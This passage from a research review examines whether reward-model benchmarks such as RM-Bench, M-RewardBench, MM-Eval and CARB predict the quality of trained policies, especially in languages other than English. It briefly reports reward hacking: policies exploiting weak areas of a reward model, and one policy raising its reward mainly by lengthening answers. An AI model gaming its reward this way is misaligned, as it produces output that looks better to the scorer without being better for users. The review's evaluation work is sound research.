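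Frick and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's average or weakest categories better predict how well the trained policy performs. They put the scores for six kinds of prompt (hard, easy, instruction following, code, mathematics, and pairs of similar answers) on a common scale, then summarized each reward model by its best category, its worst, or a point in between. For nearly every measure, the lower they set that point, the better it predicted the Arena score. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. A weak area may instead fill the training set with wrong labels, since the DPO policies here learned from a fixed set of answers and could not search for new ones that the reward model overrates. The improvement to 0.80 is also small for a sample of nine.

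### Tests matched to a particular target

A developer who cares about one quality might do better with a test built for it. Style is a good case to try, because reward models often favor long, well-formatted answers. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong explanation scored 4.66.

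RM-Bench compares right and wrong answers written by GPT-4o, except for the harmful ones, which came from an uncensored model. Each answer appears in three styles: short, long, and long with headings and bold type. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard accuracy" is accuracy on the three in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average accuracy, scored 89.0% when the right answer was more elaborate, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% on the hard comparisons, where guessing would score 50%.

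To see whether this affects training, Liu and colleagues examined four policies, each trained from a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model using PPO and a different reward model. Each reward model had been trained on a different preference dataset. They measured how much each policy's score on a chat test fell after correcting for length and formatting. As expected, reward models with higher hard accuracy tended to produce policies that depended less on style, though four policies is a very small sample.

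Liu and colleagues also compared the four reward models' scores with their policies' results in mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench (p = 0.07) and 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The p-values are consistent with a sample of twelve points, four policies in each of three areas, and points from the same policy aren't independent. The researchers used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but same-style accuracy for code, explaining that code answers usually look alike. With so few policies, a choice like this can easily change the correlation.

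*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models judge personal preference. Its 2,830 pairs come from questions whose askers had explained what they wanted from an answer. The chosen answer meets those wishes and the rejected one ignores them, though human raters found both to be of high general quality. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored about 76% in its best category. Ma and colleagues then used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and PPO training with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy. A larger language model graded the results against each asker's wishes.

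Their benchmark's ranking of the six reward models was somewhat closer to the final results than the rankings from two earlier personalized tests. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16, compared with 0.09 for both older tests, and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14. This is thin evidence, because with six items a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, and swapping two neighbors in the ranking can turn 0.14 into 0.37. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score, InternLM2-1.8B, produced the second-best policy under both methods. PPO with InternLM2-20B, which scored much higher on the benchmark, left the policy worse than before training. Some advantage over the older tests is also to be expected, because the same statements of what each asker wanted define both the benchmark and the final grades.

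The mathematics results in the best-of-N studies by Malik and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues are better evidence for matched tests, but Wen and colleagues found no advantage for matched tests under PPO.

### Newer reward models and longer training

The reward models in the 2024 studies are now old, and many of their successors are generative judges. Research since late 2025 has still found only a loose connection between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains. *R-Align* (2026) compares judges whose accuracy on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, falls between 73% and 76%. Their accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the policies they trained, and it was also a weak predictor on RewardBench 2 and on PPE's human votes. The narrow range of scores makes a strong correlation unlikely. A stricter measure, which also checks whether the judge's reasoning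 is sound, had a correlation of 0.95 on HelpSteer3. This suggests that a judge that picks the right answer for a bad reason may be poor for training. The paper also proposes a method for improving judges' reasoning, so an independent test would make the case stronger.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compares reward models of different sizes. RewardBench scores were a useful guide overall, but a higher score didn't always mean a better result on ArenaHard, a chat test. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy also did about 3% better on a mathematics competition.

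The comparison can also depend on when training stops. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, one policy learned from a specially trained judge and another from the same kind of judge without that training, and both judges reasoned before giving a verdict. The first policy's rating peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the second policy's rating was 542. When the judges answered without reasoning, the policy that learned from the specially trained judge stayed ahead throughout, with a peak of 961 against 476. In a separate experiment with successive versions of one judge, the most accurate version wasn't the best one to train with.

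This makes Malik and colleagues' PPO results harder to interpret, because they report the best checkpoint (saved version of the policy) from each reward model's runs. On that measure, a reward model whose policy improves and then collapses would score as well as one whose policy reaches the same peak and stays there. Developers need a trusted way to measure quality to pick the best checkpoint, and they may not have one for open-ended answers in a less common language.

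### Harmful prompts and other languages

These studies contain little evidence about safety. Malik and colleagues don't name the nine tasks in their PPO average. They took the tasks from the Tulu 3 evaluation suite, leaving out HumanEval and the reading test DROP, and it isn't clear whether any of the nine measures safety. Even if one does, the average could hide a large rise in refusals.

Frick and colleagues removed potentially harmful conversations from PPE's human votes and removed unsafe prompts from their DPO data. This is understandable for an experiment with members of the public, but the 77% correlation was therefore measured on ordinary requests. A reward model could do well on PPE and still score dangerous answers to harmful questions above safe ones.

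Wen and colleagues report that reward-model accuracy on safety prompts had a rank correlation with the policy's results on those prompts of 0.69 for best-of-N and 0.53 for PPO. Under PPO, though, accuracy on safety prompts correlated more strongly with the policy's results on ordinary chat, at 0.61. This is probably because their ten reward models differ only in how many training labels the researchers flipped. Flipping labels damages every skill at once, so accuracy on almost any kind of prompt indicates how damaged the reward model is. Reward models from different developers can be strong on chat and weak on safety, or the reverse, and this experiment can't show how well accuracy predicts results for them. The policies' results are also average scores from another reward model, which don't distinguish needless refusals from harmful answers.

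Liu and colleagues tested their four policies on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, and on ToxiGen, which concerns hate speech. They combined the results with those for mathematics and code and did not report a separate correlation for safety.

PPE is the most useful of these benchmarks for studying languages. Its votes cover more than 121 languages, but 8,842 of the 16,038 pairs, or 55%, are in English. Chinese has 1,823, Russian 1,779, German 568, Korean 338 and Japanese 321. The main analysis splits the results by kind of prompt, not by language, and compares them with one overall Arena score for each policy. An overall accuracy of 63% could come from a reward model that gets 63% in every language, or one that gets 70% in English and 55% elsewhere. The second model would probably be a bad choice for training a Korean assistant.

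Splitting the existing votes would help only with the larger languages. With 338 Korean pairs, a measured accuracy of 63% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The best and worst of the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues trained with are only 10 points apart. Most of the 121 languages have far fewer pairs than Korean.

There is also some reason to doubt that a correlation found in English would hold after translation. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the prompts on which they measured accuracy, but tested the policy on the original wording. Rewording that preserved the meaning had little effect on how well accuracy predicted best-of-N results, but under PPO the rank correlation kept weakening as the share of reworded prompts grew. Translation changes a prompt much more than rewording it in English does.

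## How accurately reward models rank answers in other languages

The easiest way to test a reward model in another language is to translate an English test. Every language then has the same items, so a lower score in Hindi than in English can't be due to harder questions. But translation introduces errors, and an English test has no items on problems that arise only in other languages, such as an answer that switches to English halfway through. Writing new items for each language can cover those problems, but it makes scores harder to compare between languages. Researchers built a large benchmark of each kind in 2024.

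### Translating RewardBench

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-REWARDBENCH*, used Google Translate to translate RewardBench into 23 languages, apparently counting simplified and traditional Chinese as two. People checked the translations, and the researchers removed items that were badly translated or that make sense only in English. The deleted prompts included a request for two rhymes for "moon" and others about English grammar, Excel functions or software documentation. That left 2,869 of the original 2,985 items in each language: 296 in Chat, 407 in Chat Hard, 736 in Safety and 1,430 in Reasoning. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, say professional translators produced the translations, but the original paper is clear that a machine did.

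An answer that is better in English may not be better after translation, so native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish judged a sample of the pairs. They agreed with the English labels 80 to 87% of the time before the clean-up and 94 to 98% afterwards. Most of the early disagreements were over safety items, where annotators had picked a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The researchers discussed these with the annotators and then updated the labels, so the higher figures aren't an independent check, and they cover only three of the 23 languages.

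Translation artifacts, such as mistranslated words and stiff phrasing, can affect a reward model's score even when the label stays correct. Gureja and colleagues translated the test again with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker system than Google's, and ten reward models scored 1 to 3 points lower on that version. Google's errors presumably lower scores too, but nobody has run the test with human translations to measure the effect. This makes small gaps hard to interpret. If a reward model scores 3 points lower outside English, the translation could account for a good part of the loss.

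### Losses outside English

Gureja and colleagues published scores for 23 models. The generative judges scored about 3 points lower on average in the other languages than in English, and the largest drop among them was 6 points. Classifiers dropped by more than 8 points on average and by up to 13, as did policies trained with DPO and used as reward models.

The ten models with the best multilingual scores are seven judges, two classifiers and one DPO-trained policy. The table gives their average losses in points. The last column has the published averages, which differ slightly from averages calculated from the published rows.

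| Section | Seven judges | Other three models | All ten, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.7 | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Chat Hard | 6.1 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Safety | 4.4 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| Reasoning | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

In Chat, which contains RewardBench's easy pairs, the ten models lost an average of 6.2 points, but that average describes none of them well. The judges lost almost nothing, while two of the other models lost more than 20 points each. In Chat Hard, the judges lost slightly more than the others. Reasoning, which makes up half of the items, had the smallest losses, probably because code and formulas look much the same in every language.

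Size might explain part of the judges' advantage, since they include GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, while the other three have between 7 and 13 billion parameters. But size can't explain all of it. Gemma 2 9B, a judge, and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a classifier, are about the same size and have almost the same multilingual average (76.6 and 76.2), but Gemma's scores vary much less across the languages. They range from 74.3 to 77.8, while URM's range from 64.0 in Hebrew to 79.8 in Spanish.

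Scores tend to be higher in languages with more text available for training. Averaged over all 23 models, the published table gives 70.5 for Portuguese and 64.1 for Persian, the highest and lowest. (The paper's text has slightly different figures and names Arabic as the weakest.)

M-RewardBench also has 800 items that don't come from RewardBench. They test whether a reward model can pick the better of two translations between English and either German or Chinese, with human translators' ratings as the labels. GPT-4 Turbo picked the better German translation of an English text 95% of the time when the ratings were far apart and 66% of the time when they were close. Eurus-RM-7B, a classifier, ranked fourth on these items with a score of 80.0 but eleventh on the rest of the benchmark, so comparing translations seems to be a partly separate skill.

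### What a correlation of 0.92 leaves out

English and multilingual scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.92 across the models. Even so, choosing a reward model by its English ranking would be a serious mistake for some models and languages.

The 23 models' multilingual averages range from 53.3 to 83.5. Across a range this wide, weak models score low in every language and strong ones generally score high, which alone produces a high correlation between English and multilingual scores. Averaging over languages also hides a failure in any one of them. A reward model that scores 80 in 22 languages and 57 in the last averages 79. A loss that all models share equally doesn't lower the correlation either. If every model scored exactly 10 points lower outside English, the correlation would be 1.

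Models' scores in Hebrew alone have a correlation of 0.89 with their multilingual averages. But URM, the fourth-best model overall, scores 64.0 in Hebrew, 12 points below its average. BTRM-Qwen-2-7B, another classifier, scores 6 points higher than URM in Hebrew, although its average is nearly 6 points lower. Zhou and colleagues tested URM again and found that its accuracy on Chat items was 97% in English and 56% in Hebrew, not far above guessing. Tulu 2.5 13B RM, a classifier its developers used for PPO training, scores 75.2 in Portuguese and 56.3 in Hindi.

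Accuracy can also stay the same while the verdicts on individual items change. Gureja and colleagues therefore compared each model's choices in English with its choices on the same items in another language. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two sets of choices agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

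Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of items in English and 75% in Indonesian. By chance, it would be right in both languages on 60% of items and wrong in both on 5%, so p_e is 0.65. If its choices match on 85% of items, kappa is 0.20/0.35, or 0.57. With the same two accuracies, kappa could range from −0.29, if the errors in the two languages never fall on the same item, to 0.86, if the model also gets right in English every item it gets right in Indonesian.

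Every model's choices in other languages sometimes differed from its choices in English. Most of these differences were on Chat items, which rarely have a checkable right answer. The most accurate models weren't always the most consistent. Gemma 2 9B had higher average accuracy than Llama 3 70B, but its choices changed more from language to language.

### Building items for each language

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) assembled each part of *MM-EVAL* differently rather than translating a whole preference dataset. The benchmark has 4,981 items in 18 languages, including Basque, Galician, Swahili and Telugu, which have relatively little training text.

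- **Reasoning:** an open model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote 32 solutions to each school mathematics problem in the problem's own language. The researchers paired a correct solution with an incorrect one.
- **Chat:** volunteers wrote and ranked the conversations for an earlier project, OpenAssistant.
- **Linguistics:** the items test whether a reward model can recognize rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order. Annotators with training in linguistics or language teaching compiled the word lists.
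- **Language mixing:** GPT-4o spoiled good answers by inserting words from other languages, and native speakers checked that the result was convincing.
- **Safety:** Google Translate supplied the harmful prompts and the unsafe answers, while a language model wrote the refusals directly in each language, so the refusals are also more fluent.

The linguistics and language-mixing items have no counterpart in M-RewardBench, whose makers had to delete prompts about rhyme because they don't survive translation.

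Son and colleagues report an average accuracy of 68.9% for 12 reward models and judges, but the 12 totals in their table average 66.7%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a classifier, scored highest at 76.2%, ahead of GPT-4 at 74.6%. Here are the results for five of the 12.

| Model | Kind | Reasoning | Chat | Linguistics | Language mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125 | judge | 83.5 | 72.4 | 91.7 | 82.6 |
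| GPT-4o | judge | 82.9 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 69.2 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | judge | 71.7 | 63.1 | 60.4 | 97.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | classifier | 74.6 | 63.5 | 77.5 | 83.7 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | classifier | 78.3 | 73.7 | 79.1 | 87.8 |

GPT-4o missed nearly a third of the answers with foreign words, though it could have read those words. Perhaps it treated them as a minor fault, or overlooked them because the meaning was still clear. The five classifiers averaged 80% on these items and the four OpenAI judges averaged 69%, whereas results on M-RewardBench would suggest the opposite order. A developer whose policy tends to mix languages might do better with a classifier, at least among models of that generation.

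Comparing accuracy between languages is harder. On linguistics items, accuracy was 12.8% lower in low-resource languages than in English. But Galician is the only low-resource language in that part of the test, with 75 items, and several models scored lower in German than in Galician. GPT-4 scored 92.0 in Galician and 79.3 in German, and Skywork's classifier scored 73.3 and 65.3.

In reasoning, models did better in low-resource languages than in English. GPT-4o scored 89.6 in Telugu and 78.3 in English. Son and colleagues suggest that Qwen's wrong solutions are less convincing in languages it writes poorly, which makes them easier to spot. If so, the Telugu score partly reflects how well Qwen writes Telugu. M-RewardBench avoids this problem because it uses the same answer pairs in every language.

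No language appears in all five parts of MM-Eval. Telugu has only reasoning items, and Korean has only language-mixing and safety items, so a developer who needs a reward model for ordinary Korean conversation would learn little from the Korean items. However, Son and colleagues found that MM-Eval's overall ranking matched best-of-32 results in multilingual mathematics better than M-RewardBench's did.

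### Measuring gaps between scores

Another part of MM-Eval examines the scores themselves, using 50 items in each of 122 languages. The items come from Belebele, a reading test that human translators had already produced in all of those languages. The prompt is a request for a sample reading test in a given language. The good answer is a real passage with its question and answer choices. The bad answer combines a passage, a question and choices from different tests, which don't fit together. The content is the same in every language, and the difference between the good and bad answers should be obvious to anyone who can read them.

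For each language i, take the average score of the good answers minus the average score of the bad ones, and call this gap ΔS_i. The Language Consistency Index, or LCI, divides each gap by the largest gap in any language and averages the results over all N languages:

$$\mathrm{LCI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta S_i}{\max_j \Delta S_j}$$

Here is an invented example for a judge that gives scores from 1 to 5.

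| Language | Good answers | Bad answers | Gap | Gap ÷ largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.00 |
| Korean | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Amharic | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

The LCI is (1.00 + 0.75 + 0.25)/3, or 0.67. The good answers have the higher average score in all three languages, so a ranking test with pairs this easy might show only a modest problem in Amharic. But under a KL penalty, the smaller score gap would limit training in Amharic.

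A poor reward model can still have a high LCI. One that scored good answers just 0.1 above bad ones in every language would get a perfect 1. The index also doesn't capture shifts that change the scores of good and bad answers equally, so adding a point to both Amharic averages would leave it unchanged.

The proprietary judges had an LCI of about 0.8 or higher, while open judges and classifiers rarely exceeded 0.6. In languages with less available text, good answers scored lower and bad answers scored higher, so both were closer to the middle of the scale.

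Son and colleagues read some of the verdicts of Prometheus2-8x7B, an open judge, to find out why. It gave a good English test about early humans a 5 but gave the Malayalam version a 1, criticizing a question about a device's battery life that wasn't in the test. It gave a scrambled English test a 1 but gave the Amharic version a 5, praising a passage about libraries when the passage was about courier companies. This suggests that the middling averages come from a mix of high and low scores. A judge that can barely read the text and gives 1s and 5s almost at random will average about 3 for both good and bad answers.

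### Higher scores in less common languages

Results that Zhou and colleagues reported in July 2026 seem to conflict with this. They scored identical content in 23 languages, using RewardBench for English and M-RewardBench for the rest, with four judges and four classifiers. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judges averaged 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The classifiers' average scores were lowest in English and highest in Greek, and the rank correlation between a language's share of web text and its score was −0.81. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

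The two findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues scored only the rejected answer from each pair. They left out the chosen answers because those cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for differences. MM-Eval's bad answers also got higher scores in low-resource languages. Zhou and colleagues' later study can't show whether scores for good answers rise as well.

Suppose a reward model gives good answers an average score of 4.5 in English and bad answers 2.0. In Hindi, the averages might be 5.0 and 2.5, or 4.0 and 2.5. Bad answers score 0.5 higher than in English in both cases, so scoring only bad answers wouldn't show which case holds. In the first case, good answers also score 0.5 higher, and this shift cancels in training when all the answers to a prompt are in the same language. In the second, the gap between good and bad answers shrinks from 2.5 to 1.5, and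 the policy will improve less.

On Chat items, Zhou and colleagues reported that Skywork's 8-billion-parameter classifier ranked answers correctly 99% of the time in English and 74% in Hebrew, while URM's accuracy fell from 97% to 56%. Both models scored rejected answers higher in Hebrew than in English. Raising both scores in every pair by the same amount wouldn't change accuracy, so a uniform shift can't explain these two models' results. Smaller gaps between the scores of chosen and rejected answers would explain them, although noisier scores could have the same effect. BTRM-Qwen-2-7B's accuracy was 98% in English and 97% in Hebrew, so a uniform shift is possible there.

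Either kind of change matters for a developer who applies one threshold to all languages. Zhou and colleagues set a common threshold at the median score and measured the share of answers that passed in each language. For classifiers, this share differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages, even where ranking accuracy was high. In one case, Skywork's classifier ranked a pair correctly in both English and Ukrainian, but the rejected answer scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed.

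Correcting each language's scores by a fixed amount removed an average of 61% of the difference in pass rates. The rest remained partly because the spread of scores also varies by language. The correction also requires knowing which language a text is in. When the researchers wrapped Hindi text in an English frame, a standard language-detection tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the pass rate under the English threshold rose from 50% to 75%.

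It isn't clear why unfamiliar languages get higher scores. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a model grades Hindi less strictly, for example, because it is more uncertain about what good Hindi looks like. Their main measure of uncertainty is how improbable the whole answer is to the underlying language model, and languages with more improbable answers do get higher rewards. But the improbability per token is nearly the same in every language, so the total depends mostly on the number of tokens, and reward models often give longer answers higher scores. The uncertainty explanation is more plausible because the scores also correlate with measures that don't involve token probabilities, such as how much a judge's verdict varies when it grades the same answer five times. It is still incomplete, because language predicts the score even after allowing for uncertainty. Within a single language, the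 more improbable chat answers usually got lower scores.

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) found much smaller differences between languages. It used a newer classifier, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score answers by EuroLLM-9B in seven European languages. Average scores differed by at most 0.9 points between languages, while scores within each language had a standard deviation of about 6. However, the answers weren't translations of one another. If EuroLLM writes worse Danish than English, and the classifier gives Danish answers higher scores than English answers of the same quality, the two effects would offset each other. All seven languages use the Latin alphabet, so the results don't cover Hindi, Hebrew, Arabic or Greek, where the earlier shifts were largest.

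### Cultural knowledge

A reward model that processes Thai perfectly could still misjudge whether an answer about Thai funerals is right, and translated American prompts rarely test this. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for it called CARB, with 8,576 items covering ten cultures, each with its own language. The prompts cover everyday customs, values, safety and idioms, and draw on sources such as the World Values Survey. GPT-4o turned some of the source material into questions and translated many of them, and three annotators corrected the results.

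Each item has one right answer and three wrong ones, as in RewardBench 2. A strong language model wrote the right answer using accurate reference material about the culture, while models wrote the wrong ones using material that didn't match the question. In a sample of 200 items per culture, human annotators agreed more than 80% of the time that the right answers were appropriate and the wrong ones inaccurate.

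| Model | Kind | English | Vietnamese | Arabic | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | judge | 71.5 | 78.4 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | judge | 71.5 | 73.5 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | classifier | 75.9 | 69.9 | 67.6 | 73.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | classifier | 77.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 71.0 |

Of the ten models with the highest averages, INF-ORM had the best English score and the lowest average. The top three in English were all classifiers. Across the ten, English scores correlate at −0.38 with the average. Including only the top ten by average tends to weaken any correlation, and the English items are about different customs from the Vietnamese ones. Still, a developer who picked from this group by English score would have chosen the wrong model for most of the other languages.

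The researchers also tested whether CARB scores predict how well trained policies perform. They used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu 3 8B model that Malik and colleagues used, with GRPO instead of PPO, and tested the policies on three multilingual sets of cultural and factual questions. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results (a correlation of at least 0.77), while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%. Best-of-16 selection with 20 reward models gave similar results.

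This is much better than what Malik and colleagues found for English benchmarks under PPO. The benchmark and the target both concern cultural knowledge, which probably helped. GPT-4o also helped write the benchmark and then graded the open-ended answers, so its judgments of what is culturally appropriate may have influenced both the benchmark and the grades. That can't explain the result on INCLUDE, one of the three tests, because it has fixed correct answers.

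High scores on CARB don't always reflect attention to culture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues edited answers in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, either replacing the key cultural fact or changing only the wording, the language or an explicit mention of the culture. The best models' scores changed most when the fact changed, while weaker models' scores changed more with the superficial edits. The researchers also kept the prompt in one language and translated the answer into ten languages. Two of the classifiers were biased toward English, which could lead a policy to answer Chinese prompts in English.

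Training on cultural examples raises the scores a good deal. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge to write down culture-specific criteria before its verdict raised its CARB score in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese from 62.6 to 78.8. Most of that gain may be due to the training data, since retraining RM-R1, an existing judge of the same size, on the same examples without the new method raised its score from 54.6 to 75.5.

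### Newer scores

GPT-4 Turbo had the best score in the original M-RewardBench paper, 83.5, but small open models now score higher. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained a family of judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages and compared them with other recent models.

| Judge | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 90.8 | 89.2 | 86.1 |
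| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3 | 89.1 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 89.7 | 88.5 | 84.3 |
| R3-Qwen3-14B, trained in English only | 91.0 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.6 | 89.0 | 76.3 |

These judges score only 1 to 3 points lower in other languages than in English. Multilingual training seems to help a little. The mR3 judge beats its English-only counterpart by 1.1 points on M-RewardBench and 2.0 on MM-Eval, and scores about the same in English. But Qwen3-14B already had most of this ability before either team trained it as a judge.

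Nemotron scores slightly higher than the untrained Qwen3-14B on M-RewardBench but 8 points lower on MM-Eval. M-RewardBench now hardly separates strong judges, because the five in the table score within about a point of one another. Changing the translation system can shift scores by more than that.

The mR3 judges are most accurate when they are instructed and reason in English, even for answers in other languages. They are less accurate when they reason in the language of the answer, though training improved this accuracy the most. Reasoning in that language also lets its speakers check the verdict. Native speakers of 12 languages rated the factual correctness of this reasoning on a scale of 1 to 3, giving the trained 14-billion-parameter judge 2.78 and the original Qwen model 2.06. The two models differed much less in ranking accuracy.

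The highest M-RewardBench average so far is 90.8, which an appendix to *CROCO*, by Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, reports for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B used as a judge. The paper's classifier, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores 88.2, although its preference data were entirely in English. That score is 12 points above the best classifier of 2024, and most of the old gap between classifiers and judges has closed. The remaining gap is mostly outside the large European languages. In German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, the classifier averages 90.7 and the judge 91.3. In the other 17 languages, the published averages imply about 87.3 for the classifier and 90.6 for the judge.

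## Whether those scores predict output quality in other languages

Son and colleagues tested whether reward models that score higher on their MM-Eval benchmark also pick better answers. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, wrote 32 answers to each question in a multilingual set of competition mathematics problems, and five reward models each chose one as the best. The reward models' MM-Eval scores explained 85% of the variation in how well their picks did (R² = 0.848, p = 0.0265). Their scores on RewardBench and M-RewardBench explained almost none of it.

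### How much five reward models can show

An R² of 0.848 is a correlation of 0.92. With five data points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. In a sample this small, a correlation has to reach 0.88 to be statistically significant, so even a benchmark that predicts results fairly well would usually miss that threshold. The poor results for RewardBench and M-RewardBench are therefore weak evidence against them.

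The outcome is also narrow. Anugraha and colleagues use the same collection of problems and describe it as International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 38 languages, with 22 to 27 in each. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters solved 40% of them. The 3-billion-parameter model in the best-of-32 test presumably solved far fewer, so on many problems the reward models may have had no correct answer to pick. A single result for all languages also cannot show whether MM-Eval identifies the best reward model for any one of them.

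MM-Eval's mathematics section does not seem to explain why the benchmark tracks the outcome. If the five reward models are the five classifiers in MM-Eval's main table, which are about the right size, their overall MM-Eval scores have a correlation of 0.82 with their safety scores but only 0.30 with their mathematics scores. Safety scores range from 14 to 82 and mathematics scores only from 66 to 78, so safety largely determines the overall order. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM has the best mathematics score but comes third overall. There is no obvious reason why recognizing a proper refusal should help a reward model choose between olympiad solutions, which makes it more likely that the agreement between the benchmark and the outcome is a coincidence.

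The cultural benchmark CARB has firmer support, because its scores tracked the results of 17 trained policies while M-RewardBench scores did not. Tests of language models show a similar pattern. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), models' average scores on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with human rankings of their Basque answers, while the correlation for English benchmarks was positive but not significant. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a knowledge test written in Chinese had a correlation of 0.68 with human judgments, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for Chinese translations of an English test. These results are only an analogy for reward models, because answering questions is a different skill from scoring answers.

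### Transfer and prediction

Most other experiments in this area test cross-lingual transfer, which is whether a reward model trained on English preferences improves a policy in another language. That is a separate question from whether English benchmark scores rank reward models correctly for that language.

Suppose a policy's Korean answers score 50 points on some trusted measure. Training with reward model A raises the score to 60, and training with reward model B raises it to 56, so both reward models transfer to Korean. But if B scores higher on an English benchmark, a developer who chose by that benchmark would get the worse Korean assistant.

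Researchers can demonstrate transfer with one reward model by comparing the policy before and after training. To test prediction, they have to train the same starting policy with each of many reward models, then compare the benchmark's ranking of the reward models with the ranking of the resulting policies. That takes far more computation, which is probably why there is much more evidence about transfer.

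### Scoring summaries with a reward model from another language

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, ran the most thorough transfer experiment. Their main task was summarizing articles in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They trained a separate reward model for each language on human ratings of summaries, then used each model to improve policies in all six languages. All the models started from mT5-XL, a 3.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on text in many languages, so a reward model trained only on English ratings could still process a Turkish summary.

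They improved the policies in two ways, best-of-64 selection and PPO. A judge then compared each new summary with one from the starting policy, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table shows win rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Language of the summaries | Best-of-64, own-language reward model | Best-of-64, English | Best-of-64, Vietnamese | PPO, own-language reward model | PPO, English | PPO, Vietnamese |
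|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 49.0 | 52.6 | 45.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 60.5 |
| Spanish | 59.8 | 62.7 | 56.6 | 58.8 | 59.7 | 63.1 |
| Russian | 63.0 | 70.2 | 62.8 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 52.5 |
| Turkish | 66.6 | 67.0 | 60.5 | 60.1 | 59.6 | 64.4 |
| Vietnamese | 56.5 | 62.1 | – | 61.6 | 61.2 | – |

The English reward model improved summaries in all five other languages, and under best-of-64 it did better than the reward model trained on the target language in each. Under PPO, the two were within a point of each other. The Vietnamese reward model did worse than the target-language model under best-of-64, but under PPO it produced the best policy of all six in German, Spanish, Russian and Turkish. Choosing a reward model by its best-of-64 results would therefore have missed the best one for PPO in those four languages.

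Russian had some of the largest gains under best-of-64 but almost none under PPO. The Russian policies barely moved during PPO, with KL distances from the starting policy of 0.15 or less, while the Vietnamese policies moved by 1.3 to 4.4. Low reward variance could explain this, but so could training settings that suited Russian badly, since Wu and colleagues didn't tune them for each language pair.

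Surprisingly, an English reward model can do better in Turkish than a Turkish one. Wu and colleagues suggest that a Turkish reward model learns to favor particular Turkish words that appeared by chance in well-rated summaries, and that a Turkish policy can exploit this. The words an English reward model favors are mostly English, so they do less harm. The evidence for this is thin, because a simple formula based on which words a summary contains explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model was used in its own language and 63% when it was used in another. The English reward model may also do better because it had about 14,000 rated summaries to learn from, while each of the others had fewer than 9,000.

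An alternative to transfer is to translate the ratings data and train a new reward model in the target language. Across all 30 pairs of different languages, with Google's PaLM-2-L judging best-of-64 results, transfer had an average win rate of 58.8%, compared with 57.5% for translation. Most of this advantage comes from the five pairs that use English ratings data, where transfer averaged 64.7% and translation 58.7%. In the other 25 pairs, the averages are about 0.4 points apart.

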